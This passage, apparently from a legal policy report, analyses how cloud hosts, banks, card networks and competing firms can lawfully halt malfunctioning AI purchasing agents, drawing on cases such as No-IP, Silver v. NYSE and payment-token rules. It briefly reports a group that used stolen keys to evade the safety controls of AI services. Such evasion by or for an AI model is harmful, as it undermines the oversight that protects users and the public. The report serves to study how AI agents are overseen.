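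In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see everything customers did with its products. On 6 August, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud on a vast scale. Microsoft ordered a second review. On 25 September, it announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defence because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Other services to the ministry continued.

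Microsoft said it made this decision by examining its own accounts, internal documents and messages, without looking at the customer's content. So a host can sometimes establish misuse this way, but here it took seven weeks and a tip from reporters. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere soon after the August article. A customer that can move its data has little need for a legal remedy, and cutting it off after it has moved does not stop the activity.

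### Google Cloud's mistaken suspension of Railway

Hosts also suspend customers by accident. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended many accounts, including Railway's, which hosts software for other companies. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that Railway has three million users. None of them had a contract with Google for the service they lost.

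Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, give Railway's account of that night. Google restored access to the account about twenty minutes after the first alarm, but the outage lasted around eight hours because the disks, servers and network connections each had to recover separately. Programs on AWS and on Railway's own machines kept running, but the directory used to route traffic to them was on Google Cloud, so they became unreachable once stored copies of it expired. Then GitHub, a site where developers keep their code, limited Railway's requests because so many arrived at once, which blocked some users from logging in. Khanduri and De Arkland accept responsibility for depending so heavily on one supplier.

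### Court-authorised takedowns

A company that wants to stop harmful activity on other companies' systems can ask a court to order hosts and domain registries to cut off that activity. Microsoft has done this since February 2010, when a federal court in Virginia ordered the .com registry to disable more than 270 domain names used to control Waledac, a network of infected computers. In December 2024, Microsoft went to the same court over a group that had used stolen customer keys to get into its AI services and evade their safety controls, and the court let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme.

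The US Justice Department applies for such orders too. In 2011, a court in Connecticut let the department take over the servers controlling Coreflood, a program that stole banking details, and send infected computers a command to stop running the program. Such a command is closer to a remote off switch than a domain seizure is.

Microsoft typically relies on the federal hacking statute, trespass to chattels, and trademark law, because criminals misuse its name. The trespass claim is stronger here than it was against Intel's former employee, since malware does impair the computers it infects. The Justice Department can use statutes that allow injunctions against fraud and illegal interception. The defendants are often unknown, so the complaint names them as "John Does". Hosts and registries that may have done nothing wrong then do the practical work.

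Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal court can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side. The applicant must show by sworn evidence that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the defendant could be heard. Its lawyer must also certify what they did to give notice, or why the court should not require it. In malware cases, the reason for not giving notice is that a warned defendant could move to new servers and delete the evidence within minutes. Parler also asked for an order without notice but left out the certificate, so the judge made it notify AWS and held a hearing three days later.

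The order normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the court extends it, and the applicant usually has to put up security for the losses a wrongful order would cause. The rule protects a defendant who appears in court to object, but it does much less for someone else who uses the same server or domain.

### The No-IP case

Vitalwerks, a Nevada company, runs No-IP, a service that gives a fixed name to a computer whose numerical address keeps changing. People use it to reach home computers and security cameras from elsewhere. Criminals also used it to control two malware families, Bladabindi and Jenxcus. On 19 June 2014, Microsoft sued in a federal court in Nevada, accusing two men of creating and spreading the malware and Vitalwerks of doing too little to prevent the abuse.

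On 26 June, the court gave Microsoft control over more than twenty of No-IP's domains without first hearing from Vitalwerks. Microsoft had identified over 18,000 malicious names under them. It planned to direct all requests for No-IP's names through its own servers, block the malicious ones and let the rest through.

Microsoft took over on 30 June, but the filter failed, and legitimate names stopped working along with the malicious ones. Press reports at the time said the disruption affected about 1.8 million customers and four million names, so fewer than one in two hundred of the affected names were malicious. Microsoft blamed a technical error. Vitalwerks said that Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic, and that it would have removed the malicious names itself if Microsoft had asked.

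Microsoft returned the domains within days and settled with Vitalwerks on 9 July, when the companies agreed to disable the malicious names permanently. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved and said it regretted any inconvenience to customers. The public statement did not offer those customers any money. The court had reasonably approved a selective halt, but nobody who knew No-IP's traffic was there to question whether Microsoft could carry it out.

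### One cloud host in the purchasing case

Suppose one of the two cloud hosts runs 5,000 of the 10,000 purchasing agents for 200 businesses. Its half of the loop costs $500,000 a minute. The host sees 5,000 programs sending steady traffic to three marketplaces, which could just as easily be normal traffic for a busy week.

A host that learns of the repeated orders from a marketplace still needs authority to act. Under terms like Microsoft's, it would struggle to name a breach, because the businesses are mainly harming themselves. Terms like AWS's are more promising because they let a host act when a use "could" expose a third party to liability, and sellers might face claims over the unwanted orders. The safest authority is the customer's consent. A host could ask for this in advance, through a setting that allows the host to pause a named program when a marketplace reports a loop.

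The host should also avoid suspending whole accounts. It could block only those programs' connections to the three marketplaces, which would leave the websites and payrolls running. The block would stop good orders along with bad ones, costing about $1 million an hour if the losses divide evenly.

The slower the restart, the surer a host must be before halting agents. If recovery took eight hours, as Railway's did, even a brief halt would cost about $8 million. If the businesses would have noticed the loop themselves within an hour, the halt would save at most $30 million. The host would then need to think the loop at least 27% likely before acting, compared with about 3% if the restart were instant.

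A court order would come too late to help. Microsoft took control of No-IP's domains eleven days after it sued, and the full loop would cost $1.44 billion in a single day.

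## When may banks and payment networks stop an agent's payments?

Banks approve or decline card payments within seconds, so they can respond to a runaway agent far sooner than a court can, although declining a payment does not stop the agent itself. In the United States, a bank's contract with its customer usually lets it decline a card payment that looks suspicious. European Union law lets a bank block a card only on certain grounds, and a merely faulty agent may not meet any of them.

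### One purchase, from order to payment

Suppose an agent orders a $100 box of printer paper for a business and gives the marketplace the business's card details. The marketplace sends a payment request to its bank, the acquirer. The acquirer passes the request through the card network to the issuing bank, which gave the business its card. The issuing bank checks the account and the risk of fraud, then approves or declines the payment. An approval reserves the $100, which the marketplace usually collects when the paper ships.

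| Party | Before approval | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| The business | Cancel the agent's instruction; ask its bank to block the card | Ask for a refund; dispute the payment with its bank |
| Marketplace | Refuse the order | Cancel the order or refund it |
| Acquirer | Refuse to process the marketplace's payments | Take a disputed sum back from the marketplace |
| Card network | Reject a request that fails its checks | Rule on a dispute between the two banks |
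| Issuing bank | Decline the payment; block the card | Start a chargeback, which reverses the payment |

If the bank blocks the card after approving the payment, the marketplace can usually still collect the $100. A chargeback might recover it, but the networks allow chargebacks only for listed reasons, such as fraud, goods that never arrived or a single purchase charged twice. A reordering loop doesn't fit these reasons well, because each order is a separate purchase, the business gave the agent its card, and the paper arrives as described. The business would mostly depend on the marketplace's returns policy.

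### What a stopped payment leaves running

When a bank declines a payment, the agent may try another card, ask to pay by invoice or go to another seller. An agent caught in a reordering loop might even try to pay more often.

A refused payment does not cancel a contract either. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. If a seller has accepted an order and the bank then declines the card, the buyer may still owe the price, or damages for backing out. Many online sellers avoid this problem by accepting an order only when they ship it. Orders on invoice are riskier for both sides, because the seller ships before being paid and may find out only later that the buyer didn't want the goods.

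Blocking a card also stops payments unrelated to the agent, such as the business's insurance or web hosting. To avoid that, the bank needs a way to tell the agent's payments from the rest.

### How Visa and Mastercard identify an agent

When an agent enters an ordinary card number on a checkout page, the payment can look fraudulent. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a law firm's analysis, explains that a common fraud check uses signs such as typing rhythm and network address. An agent often connects from a data centre and doesn't type at all, so the bank asks for proof that a person is present, such as a code sent by text message. The agent can't provide it, so the payment fails. Some banks are probably stopping lawful agents this way without intending to.

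Visa and Mastercard now offer schemes that give an agent its own token, a number that stands in for the real card number. Under Visa's scheme, the company behind the agent registers with Visa and receives an identifier. The cardholder adds a card, proves their identity to the issuing bank and approves an instruction using a passkey, a login stored on their device. The agent then requests payment details for a particular amount and seller. Visa compares this request with the instruction, and later with the seller's request. If everything matches, the issuing bank makes the final decision, a Visa executive explained in PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*.

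These checks would catch some loops. If the instruction was to buy one box of paper, Visa should reject the request to pay for a second. But every order in the loop might pass if the instruction was to keep the storeroom stocked.

Sellers can check the agent too. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent signs its requests with a digital key and the seller verifies the signature. Visa (2026) has also announced a directory of agents and sellers it has verified, and a signal that would help issuing banks judge how far to trust a token.

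Mastercard's similar scheme, Agent Pay, requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay. The seller's content delivery network, which handles the website's incoming traffic, can then admit approved agents and block others, according to Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*. A version for automated payments, Agent Pay for Machines, lets an organisation set spending limits that Mastercard enforces in software. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, a draft standard, would add tamper-evident proof of what the user authorised.

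### Who can revoke an agent's token

The cardholder can withdraw the instruction, but the agent may have to send the cancellation. In the version offered by Cybersource, a Visa company, the agent does this when the customer changes their mind, and it works only before anyone has used the payment details. The cardholder may also have to prove their identity first. A business whose agent is malfunctioning would do better to call its bank.

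The issuing bank can suspend or delete the token. In an example from Mastercard's *Token Life Cycle Management*, the bank suspends the tokens on a lost phone, the cardholder receives a notice, and the bank restores the tokens if the phone turns up. StraitsX's *Token Lifecycle*, a card company's guide, notes that the card itself keeps working. These guides cover tokens in general, but the same method would suit an agent well because the bank could stop one agent while staff kept using the card.

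A seller that stores a customer's token has less control. According to J.P. Morgan's *Token lifecycle*, sellers can suspend some stored tokens but not Visa's.

Under the terms in Cybersource's *Token Management Service*, Visa or another payment network can, at its "sole discretion", ask a business to delete any token the business holds. The business must make reasonable efforts to comply.

Visa also controls who is registered, so it could halt many agents at once. It lets one company, an "agent enabler", hold a single identifier on behalf of many smaller companies that make agents. If Visa withdrew that identifier, it would presumably stop all of those companies' agents, including those that worked properly. Visa's developer guide covers joining the scheme in detail but has no procedure for expelling a member or appealing against expulsion.

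### The European rules on blocking

In the European Union, Article 68 of the second Payment Services Directive (2015) lets a bank reserve a contractual right to block a "payment instrument". The directive defines this term broadly enough that it probably covers an agent's token. The bank may block the instrument only for objectively justified reasons relating to its security, suspected unauthorised or fraudulent use, or, if it carries credit, a significantly higher risk that the customer will be unable to pay.

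The bank must tell the customer about the block and the reasons for it, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless doing so would compromise security or break another law. Once the reasons no longer exist, the bank must unblock the instrument or replace it. Banks can contract out of some of the directive's protections for business customers, but not these.

Article 79 also bars a bank from refusing an authorised payment that meets all the conditions in the customer's contract, unless another law forbids the payment. If the bank refuses a payment, it must notify the customer by the end of the next business day. It must also give its reasons, if possible, and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind the refusal.

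If an agent gets stuck in a reordering loop, a bank could reasonably suspect fraud in the first few minutes and block the payments, because a stolen card can produce the same burst of purchases. If the business then confirmed that the agent was its own and should continue, most of that suspicion would disappear, and under these rules the bank would have to lift the block even if its staff thought the business was making a mistake. The bank could argue that the business never consented to the repeat orders, but that is hard to maintain once the business has said the agent should continue.

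Spending limits are a safer basis for refusing a payment. Article 68 lets the bank and the customer agree on them in advance. An order above the limit fails the contract's conditions, so the bank can refuse it without having to suspect wrongdoing.

The EU is replacing the directive. Member states' ambassadors approved the agreed text on 22 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026), and Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) forecast formal adoption by early summer. The main rules will apply 21 months after the new regulation enters into force, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published*, so Article 68 will govern blocks until at least early 2028. The new regulation requires banks to monitor payments more closely and ties refunds to failures in that monitoring,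 according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published*. This will give banks more reason to block payments when in doubt.

### The American rules on refusal

US law has no general equivalent of Article 68. The rules depend on how the agent pays and whether its operator is a consumer or a business.

| Payment | If the bank wrongly refuses it | If somebody makes it without authority |
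|---|---|---|
| Consumer's debit card or electronic transfer | The Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes the bank liable for resulting losses, with exceptions | Regulation E limits the consumer's loss, to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days |
| Business debit card | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract and the network's rules |
| Credit card | Depends mainly on the contract | The cardholder owes at most $50, with an exception for some business cards |
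| Cheque | The Uniform Commercial Code makes the bank liable for actual damages | The bank usually bears the loss |
| Business wire transfer | The bank is liable only if it had expressly agreed to accept the order | The business may bear the loss if the bank followed an agreed security procedure |

Section 4-402 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with variations, makes a bank liable for "wrongful dishonour". A bank that refuses to pay a cheque it should have paid owes its customer for the harm, which can include lost business. An operator whose agent has been cut off by the bank can't use this rule for card payments, because it covers only an "item", and the Code's definition of that word excludes credit and debit card slips. A business that wants compensation for a declined card must usually rely on its contract, and card contracts commonly let the bank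 decline suspicious payments.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers only consumers, so it does not protect the four hundred businesses in the purchasing case. Even for consumers, it fits agents poorly. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. If a consumer asks an agent to buy a replacement filter and the agent buys the wrong one at twice the price, FBT Gibbons think the payment probably counts as authorised, because the consumer gave the agent access.

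When a consumer has given someone else their card details, Regulation E treats that person's payments as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise, so telling the bank early improves the consumer's position. But a bank might borrow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in Amazon's case against Perplexity and argue that an agent is only a tool, so the consumer started the payment personally. No court appears to have decided this.

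*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa introduced a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's rules now require identity checks under its agent scheme and the use of the agent's token, while Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents as of April. An issuing bank therefore has a clear basis for refusing a Visa payment from an agent that skipped these steps, but must rely on general rules on authentication and stored cards for Mastercard payments. Both networks' rules bind banks, and a cardholder who loses access has no direct contract with the network to enforce.

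### DataCell v. Valitor

In December 2010, Visa Europe and Mastercard stopped WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, from collecting donations through their networks. DataCell, an Icelandic company that handled WikiLeaks' donations, got around the block in June 2011 by signing a contract with Valitor, an Icelandic payment processor that worked with both networks. Valitor tested and opened the payment gateway but soon closed it, "without any plausible explanation" in WikiLeaks' words, according to Finextra's *Icelandic court orders Valitor to process WikiLeaks donations*.

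DataCell sued Valitor for breach of contract and won in July 2012. Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the decision on 24 April 2013. The court called the refusal baseless and gave Valitor 15 days to resume processing or pay 800,000 kronur (about $6,800) a day, according to American Banker's *Iceland’s Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments*. Valitor had known what the gateway was for when it signed and had no evidence that the donations were illegal, according to The Green Sheet.

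Valitor then resumed the payments, according to American Banker's *WikiLeaks Sees Credit Card Donations Return After Court Ruling*. In 2019, a Reykjavik court ordered it to pay 1.2 billion kronur, about $10 million, to DataCell and Sunshine Press, WikiLeaks' publisher. Because Valitor had resumed processing, the award was more likely for donations lost while the gateway was closed than for failure to obey the 2013 order, the reason given in News Sniffer's *Iceland court orders Visa & Mastercard partner Valitor to pay $10mn*. Valitor planned to appeal, so it may not have paid that amount.

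The case is a good precedent, at least in Iceland, for a company whose processor agreed to handle agent payments and then refused. But it concerned the payee's contract, so an operator whose bank declines its agent's purchases would need a similar promise in its own contract. Restoring the payments also took almost two years, and few businesses could survive that long without another source of income.

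### Stablecoins and the Circle lawsuit

An agent can avoid card networks by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, designed its x402 protocol to let agents pay websites this way. FBT Gibbons notes that these payments settle instantly and carry no right to a chargeback. But many stablecoin issuers can freeze the tokens at a particular wallet address, so they too can stop an agent's payments.

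On 1 April 2026, an attacker took about $280 million from Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency trading platform. Investors then sued Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, for failing to freeze the stolen coins, according to The Block's *Circle hit with class action lawsuit over alleged inaction* (2026). They allege that the attacker moved $230 million in USDC between blockchains through Circle's infrastructure. According to Coin Insider's *Circle Faces Class Action Over Alleged Failure to Freeze Stolen USDC*, they also note that Circle had frozen 16 wallets in an unrelated matter nine days earlier.

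Bloomberg analyst James Seyffart thought Circle's reliance on court orders was a weak excuse. In a post quoted in ForkLog's *Drift Protocol Investors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Circle*, he argued that an issuer with the power to freeze funds should use it on hacked funds. This is persuasive when the theft is obvious, but less so when two people claim the same coins or a business says its agent overspent, because the issuer would have to judge the dispute without anything like the card networks' rules.

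The GENIUS Act, a US law enacted in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze coins. The law, which takes effect by January 2027, doesn't give an agent's operator the right to have coins frozen on request. Whether Circle should pay for waiting is a question of liability for late halts.

### The card network in the purchasing case

If the ten thousand purchasing agents all paid with agent tokens, the network could identify them and stop their card payments on all three marketplaces at once, though they could still order on invoice.

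Spending limits would work even if nobody recognised the loop. Each looping agent spends $100 a minute, so a daily limit of $1,000 would stop its card payments within ten minutes and cap total card losses that day at $10 million. A $5,000 limit would raise the maximum loss to $50 million, so businesses would have to weigh the need for occasional large orders against the potential losses from a fault.

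The issuing banks could also ask their customers before suspending tokens. A business with 25 looping agents would make 25 purchases a minute, which might well trigger a fraud alert. If the bank messaged the business to ask whether it recognised the payments, and it said no, the bank could suspend those 25 tokens with its customer's consent and leave the card working.

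## May competing companies halt agents together, as stock exchanges do?

In the United States and the European Union, competing companies may generally warn each other about faulty agents and then decide separately whether to stop them. If the companies agree to stop the agents together, they risk breaking competition law, although a short, narrow halt for a real fault might well survive a legal challenge. American stock exchanges can halt trading together because Congress has provided for joint action and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, approves their rules. Companies that run agents have no similar law providing for joint halts and no regulator to approve their rules.

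### When a joint refusal to deal is unlawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so it does not apply to a company that turns a customer away on its own. If competitors agree to turn the same customer away, their agreement is a group boycott. Courts condemn some group boycotts automatically, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", by deciding whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps.

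A business harmed by an unlawful boycott can recover three times its loss, plus legal costs. Each participant is liable for the whole sum and, under *Texas Industries v. Radcliff* (1981), cannot make the others contribute.

In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court limited the rule that makes boycotts automatically illegal to agreements among direct competitors. A model provider and a card network do not compete, so a court would judge their agreement to stop an agent under the rule of reason. Three marketplaces that agree to refuse the same agents face more risk because they compete with each other, so the automatic rule could apply.

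A safety motive offers limited protection from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden engineers to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the society was treating competition itself as the danger. Companies that halt a reordering loop have a better argument, since a market works badly when a fault causes orders that nobody wants.

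Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Regulators usually treat a collective boycott as a restriction by object, so they do not have to prove its effects. Such an agreement is still lawful if it improves production or distribution, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Refusing repeat orders for an hour would be easier to justify as necessary than refusing all agents for a day. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

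Fair procedure also matters under EU competition law. *European Superleague Company* (2023) concerned the power of football's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, to refuse approval to rival competitions and punish clubs that joined them. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a power restricts competition by object unless transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria and procedures govern it. The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in a 1963 case about telephone lines.

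### Silver v. New York Stock Exchange

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that were not members of the New York Stock Exchange. They traded shares and bonds that had no central marketplace, so they depended on private telephone wires to other dealers for the latest prices. One of the firms had wires to ten members of the exchange. The exchange required its members to seek approval for such wires, and in the summer of 1958 it temporarily approved most of the ten wires.

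On 12 February 1959, the exchange withdrew its approval without warning Silver and told its members to disconnect him. By the beginning of March, he had lost the wires, as well as the ticker that brought him prices from the exchange floor. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why. The exchange repeatedly told him that its policy was not to disclose its reasons. One of his firms soon stopped operating, and the other shrank.

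Silver sued that April. The trial judge found an automatic violation of the Sherman Act, but an appeals court reversed. It reasoned that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required the exchange to police its members and therefore exempted this policing from antitrust law.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the joint removal of the wires would have been an automatic antitrust violation if the 1934 Act had not existed. The Court considered the members' action collective even though they had promised to obey the exchange when they joined, before anyone had considered Silver. Their willingness to keep trading with him by other means did not excuse it. The 1934 Act could justify a joint refusal, but only as far as necessary to make the Act work.

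The exchange could not rely on that justification because it had refused to tell Silver the charges or let him answer them. The Court held the exchange liable without considering whether its reasons, most of which emerged during the lawsuit, were good. The Court expected that the exchange could hold hearings quickly enough to protect investors, and pointed out that members accused of breaking the rules already got hearings.

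Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice John Harlan, objected in dissent that a swindler could now collect triple damages from an exchange that had cut him off without a hearing, even if the exchange could prove the swindle. He also thought the public interest might sometimes require swift preliminary action. That concern applies to agents too, since nobody could hold hearings for four hundred businesses in the first minute of a reordering loop. But Silver had asked for an explanation after the exchange's decision and received none, so the ruling arguably allows an immediate halt if reasons and a chance to reply follow promptly.

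### How Northwest Wholesale Stationers narrowed the rule

Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a cooperative through which about 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest bought their stock. In 1978, its members expelled a retailer called Pacific Stationery without notice, reasons or a hearing. Pacific said it was expelled for selling wholesale as well as retail, while Northwest said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership.

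An appeals court relied on *Silver* to find an automatic antitrust violation, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery & Printing Co.* (1985). It held that providing or omitting a hearing does not change whether a boycott or expulsion is lawful under antitrust law. Procedure had mattered in *Silver* because the exchange needed the 1934 Act to excuse conduct that was otherwise illegal.

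The Court also said that an expulsion like Pacific's is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. Pacific had not shown that Northwest had either, so the rule of reason applied.

If a few small model providers jointly refused to serve a business with dangerous agents, the business could go elsewhere, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. A joint refusal by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be harder to defend, because nearly all of the thirty agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on those companies' models. These three companies are the best able to stop an agent by acting together, but they would also run the greatest legal risk if they did.

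### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development for safety. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said publicly the same day that they agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide.

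The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object only to an agreement among the companies. That will be hard to prove, because publicly supporting a rival's proposal is not the same as promising to carry it out.

Amodei had already written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley said he would not support one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

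Lawyers disagree about whether the companies need new legislation. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill that would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

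In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which a panel of antitrust experts answered a question about rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the authorities. One suggested promptly using business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The same expert warned that industries have a long history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

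Guidance would help less than these answers imply. A business review letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so subscribers or halted businesses could still sue. The Justice Department and the FTC have also withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors without replacing them. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidelines should contain, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity.

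Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the bill that Schnabel and Crane support, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), in July. It has not become law, but it would give AI companies a defence to antitrust claims over good-faith cooperation against certain security risks. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, the defence would cover agreements to delay or limit AI if the companies notify the Justice Department in writing. However, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes the risks as "defined national security risks", which are unlikely to include unwanted printer paper.

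### Slowing development compared with halting running agents

The subscribers' lawsuit and the Chamber's question concern how fast companies release new technology. A joint halt to agents already at work raises a different competition problem. Model providers compete mainly by improving their models, so an agreement to slow down restrains their main form of competition. It also affects every customer and might last for years. A halt to faulty agents could last an hour and affect only the customers whose agents have the fault. Companies can also usually show better evidence of harm from faulty agents, such as thousands of duplicate orders, than of danger from a model that does not yet exist.

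A halt is more troublesome than slower development in one respect, because it singles out particular businesses, as the exchange singled out Silver, while slower development affects customers broadly. The legal risk grows if the target also competes with the companies that stop it. Amazon acted alone when it blocked Meta's Muse assistant. If it had agreed with eBay to do so, Meta could have alleged a boycott by two major marketplaces, one of them a competitor. An agreement to refuse repeat orders from any faulty agent, whoever made the agent, would be much easier to defend.

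### Sharing warnings instead of agreeing to act

Companies can avoid much of this antitrust risk by sharing facts and then making their own decisions. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), builders could reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price. Some reserved all the cement they needed for one job with each of several manufacturers, then took all of it if the market price rose. The manufacturers shared details of these contracts so that each could refuse to deliver more than a job required. The Supreme Court found no antitrust violation. A marketplace that warns others about repeated orders could make a similar argument, although courts sometimes infer a secret agreement when rivals exchange information and then act alike.

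The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts private companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats and defences, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. It expressly does not permit boycotts, price-fixing or exchanges of customer lists. Two cloud hosts could therefore share the technical signs of an agent that was breaking into accounts, but the Act would not protect an agreement to refuse service to the agent's operator.

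The reordering loop probably falls outside the Act. The Act covers unauthorised efforts to harm computer systems or the information on them, and the purchasing agents are using accounts their operators gave them.

Companies also can't count on the Act staying in force. Congress let it lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. ArcaMax, a news site, reported that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency were among the obstacles to a long-term renewal. A company that wants to share warnings now should first check that Congress has extended the Act again. Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected even if it has since lapsed.

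### Why stock exchanges can halt together

A broker that joins an exchange agrees by contract to follow its rules. The exchange must file proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject those that need its approval. Since 1975, the SEC has also reviewed exchanges' decisions to discipline members or deny someone access, so a person in Silver's position could now appeal to the SEC. The Court said in *Silver* that this kind of review would present a different case. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), it held that antitrust law did not apply to brokers' commissions because the SEC supervised them.

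A separate provision, Section 11A of the Exchange Act, also added in 1975, lets the SEC authorise or require exchanges to act jointly in running a national market system. They do so through national market system plans, written arrangements that the SEC must approve. Under one such plan, if a share's price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes, and the other exchanges must observe the pause.

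Stock exchanges halt the entire market under matching rules that each adopted with the SEC's approval. The trigger is a fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
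| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% triggers can each stop trading only once a day. The 7% trigger stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread.

The SEC can also order halts itself under Section 12(k) of the Exchange Act. It can suspend trading in one security for up to 10 business days. It can suspend all trading for up to 90 calendar days, but only if it notifies the President and the President does not disapprove. In an emergency, it can change market rules or impose restrictions for up to 10 business days, which it can extend to a total of 30 calendar days.

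The SEC once suspended trading in a company's shares for over a year through a series of ten-day orders. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. A law on halting agents would need a similar limit on renewals, because otherwise an authority could make a temporary halt permanent without meeting the stricter requirements for a permanent ban.

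### Immunity for exchanges that act as regulators

A trader who loses money in a halt usually cannot recover it from the exchange. American appeals courts give exchanges absolute immunity from damages claims over regulatory work the Exchange Act assigns to them, such as suspending trading. The courts reason that the exchange acts under the SEC's supervision and does work the SEC would otherwise have to do.

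This immunity protects even an exchange accused of acting in bad faith. In *DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq* (2005), a trading firm accused Nasdaq of fraud for waiting too long to announce that it would cancel certain trades. A federal appeals court in New York held that Nasdaq was immune and refused to make an exception for fraud.

An exchange loses this protection when it acts as an ordinary business. In *Weissman v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (2007), another appeals court denied immunity for advertisements that promoted Nasdaq and the companies listed on it. Lawsuits over Nasdaq's handling of Facebook's 2012 share offering and over the London Metal Exchange's cancellation of nickel trades in 2022 have also tested the limits of exchanges' legal protection.

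A marketplace that halts agents could not expect the immunity that stock exchanges have. No statute requires it to regulate agents, and no agency supervises how it does so. It also earns money from the trade it would stop or allow, which makes its decision look commercial. Exchanges earn money from trading too, but the SEC can review and punish an exchange that neglects its duties.

### What the companies that run agents lack

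| Element | Stock exchanges | Companies that run agents |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Brokers accept a common set of rules | Each company has its own customers and terms |
| Supervisor | The SEC approves rules and reviews decisions | No agency approves rules for joint halts |
| Common measure of danger | The fall in the S&P 500 | None |
| Legal mandate | Section 11A provides for joint action | No US statute provides for joint halts |

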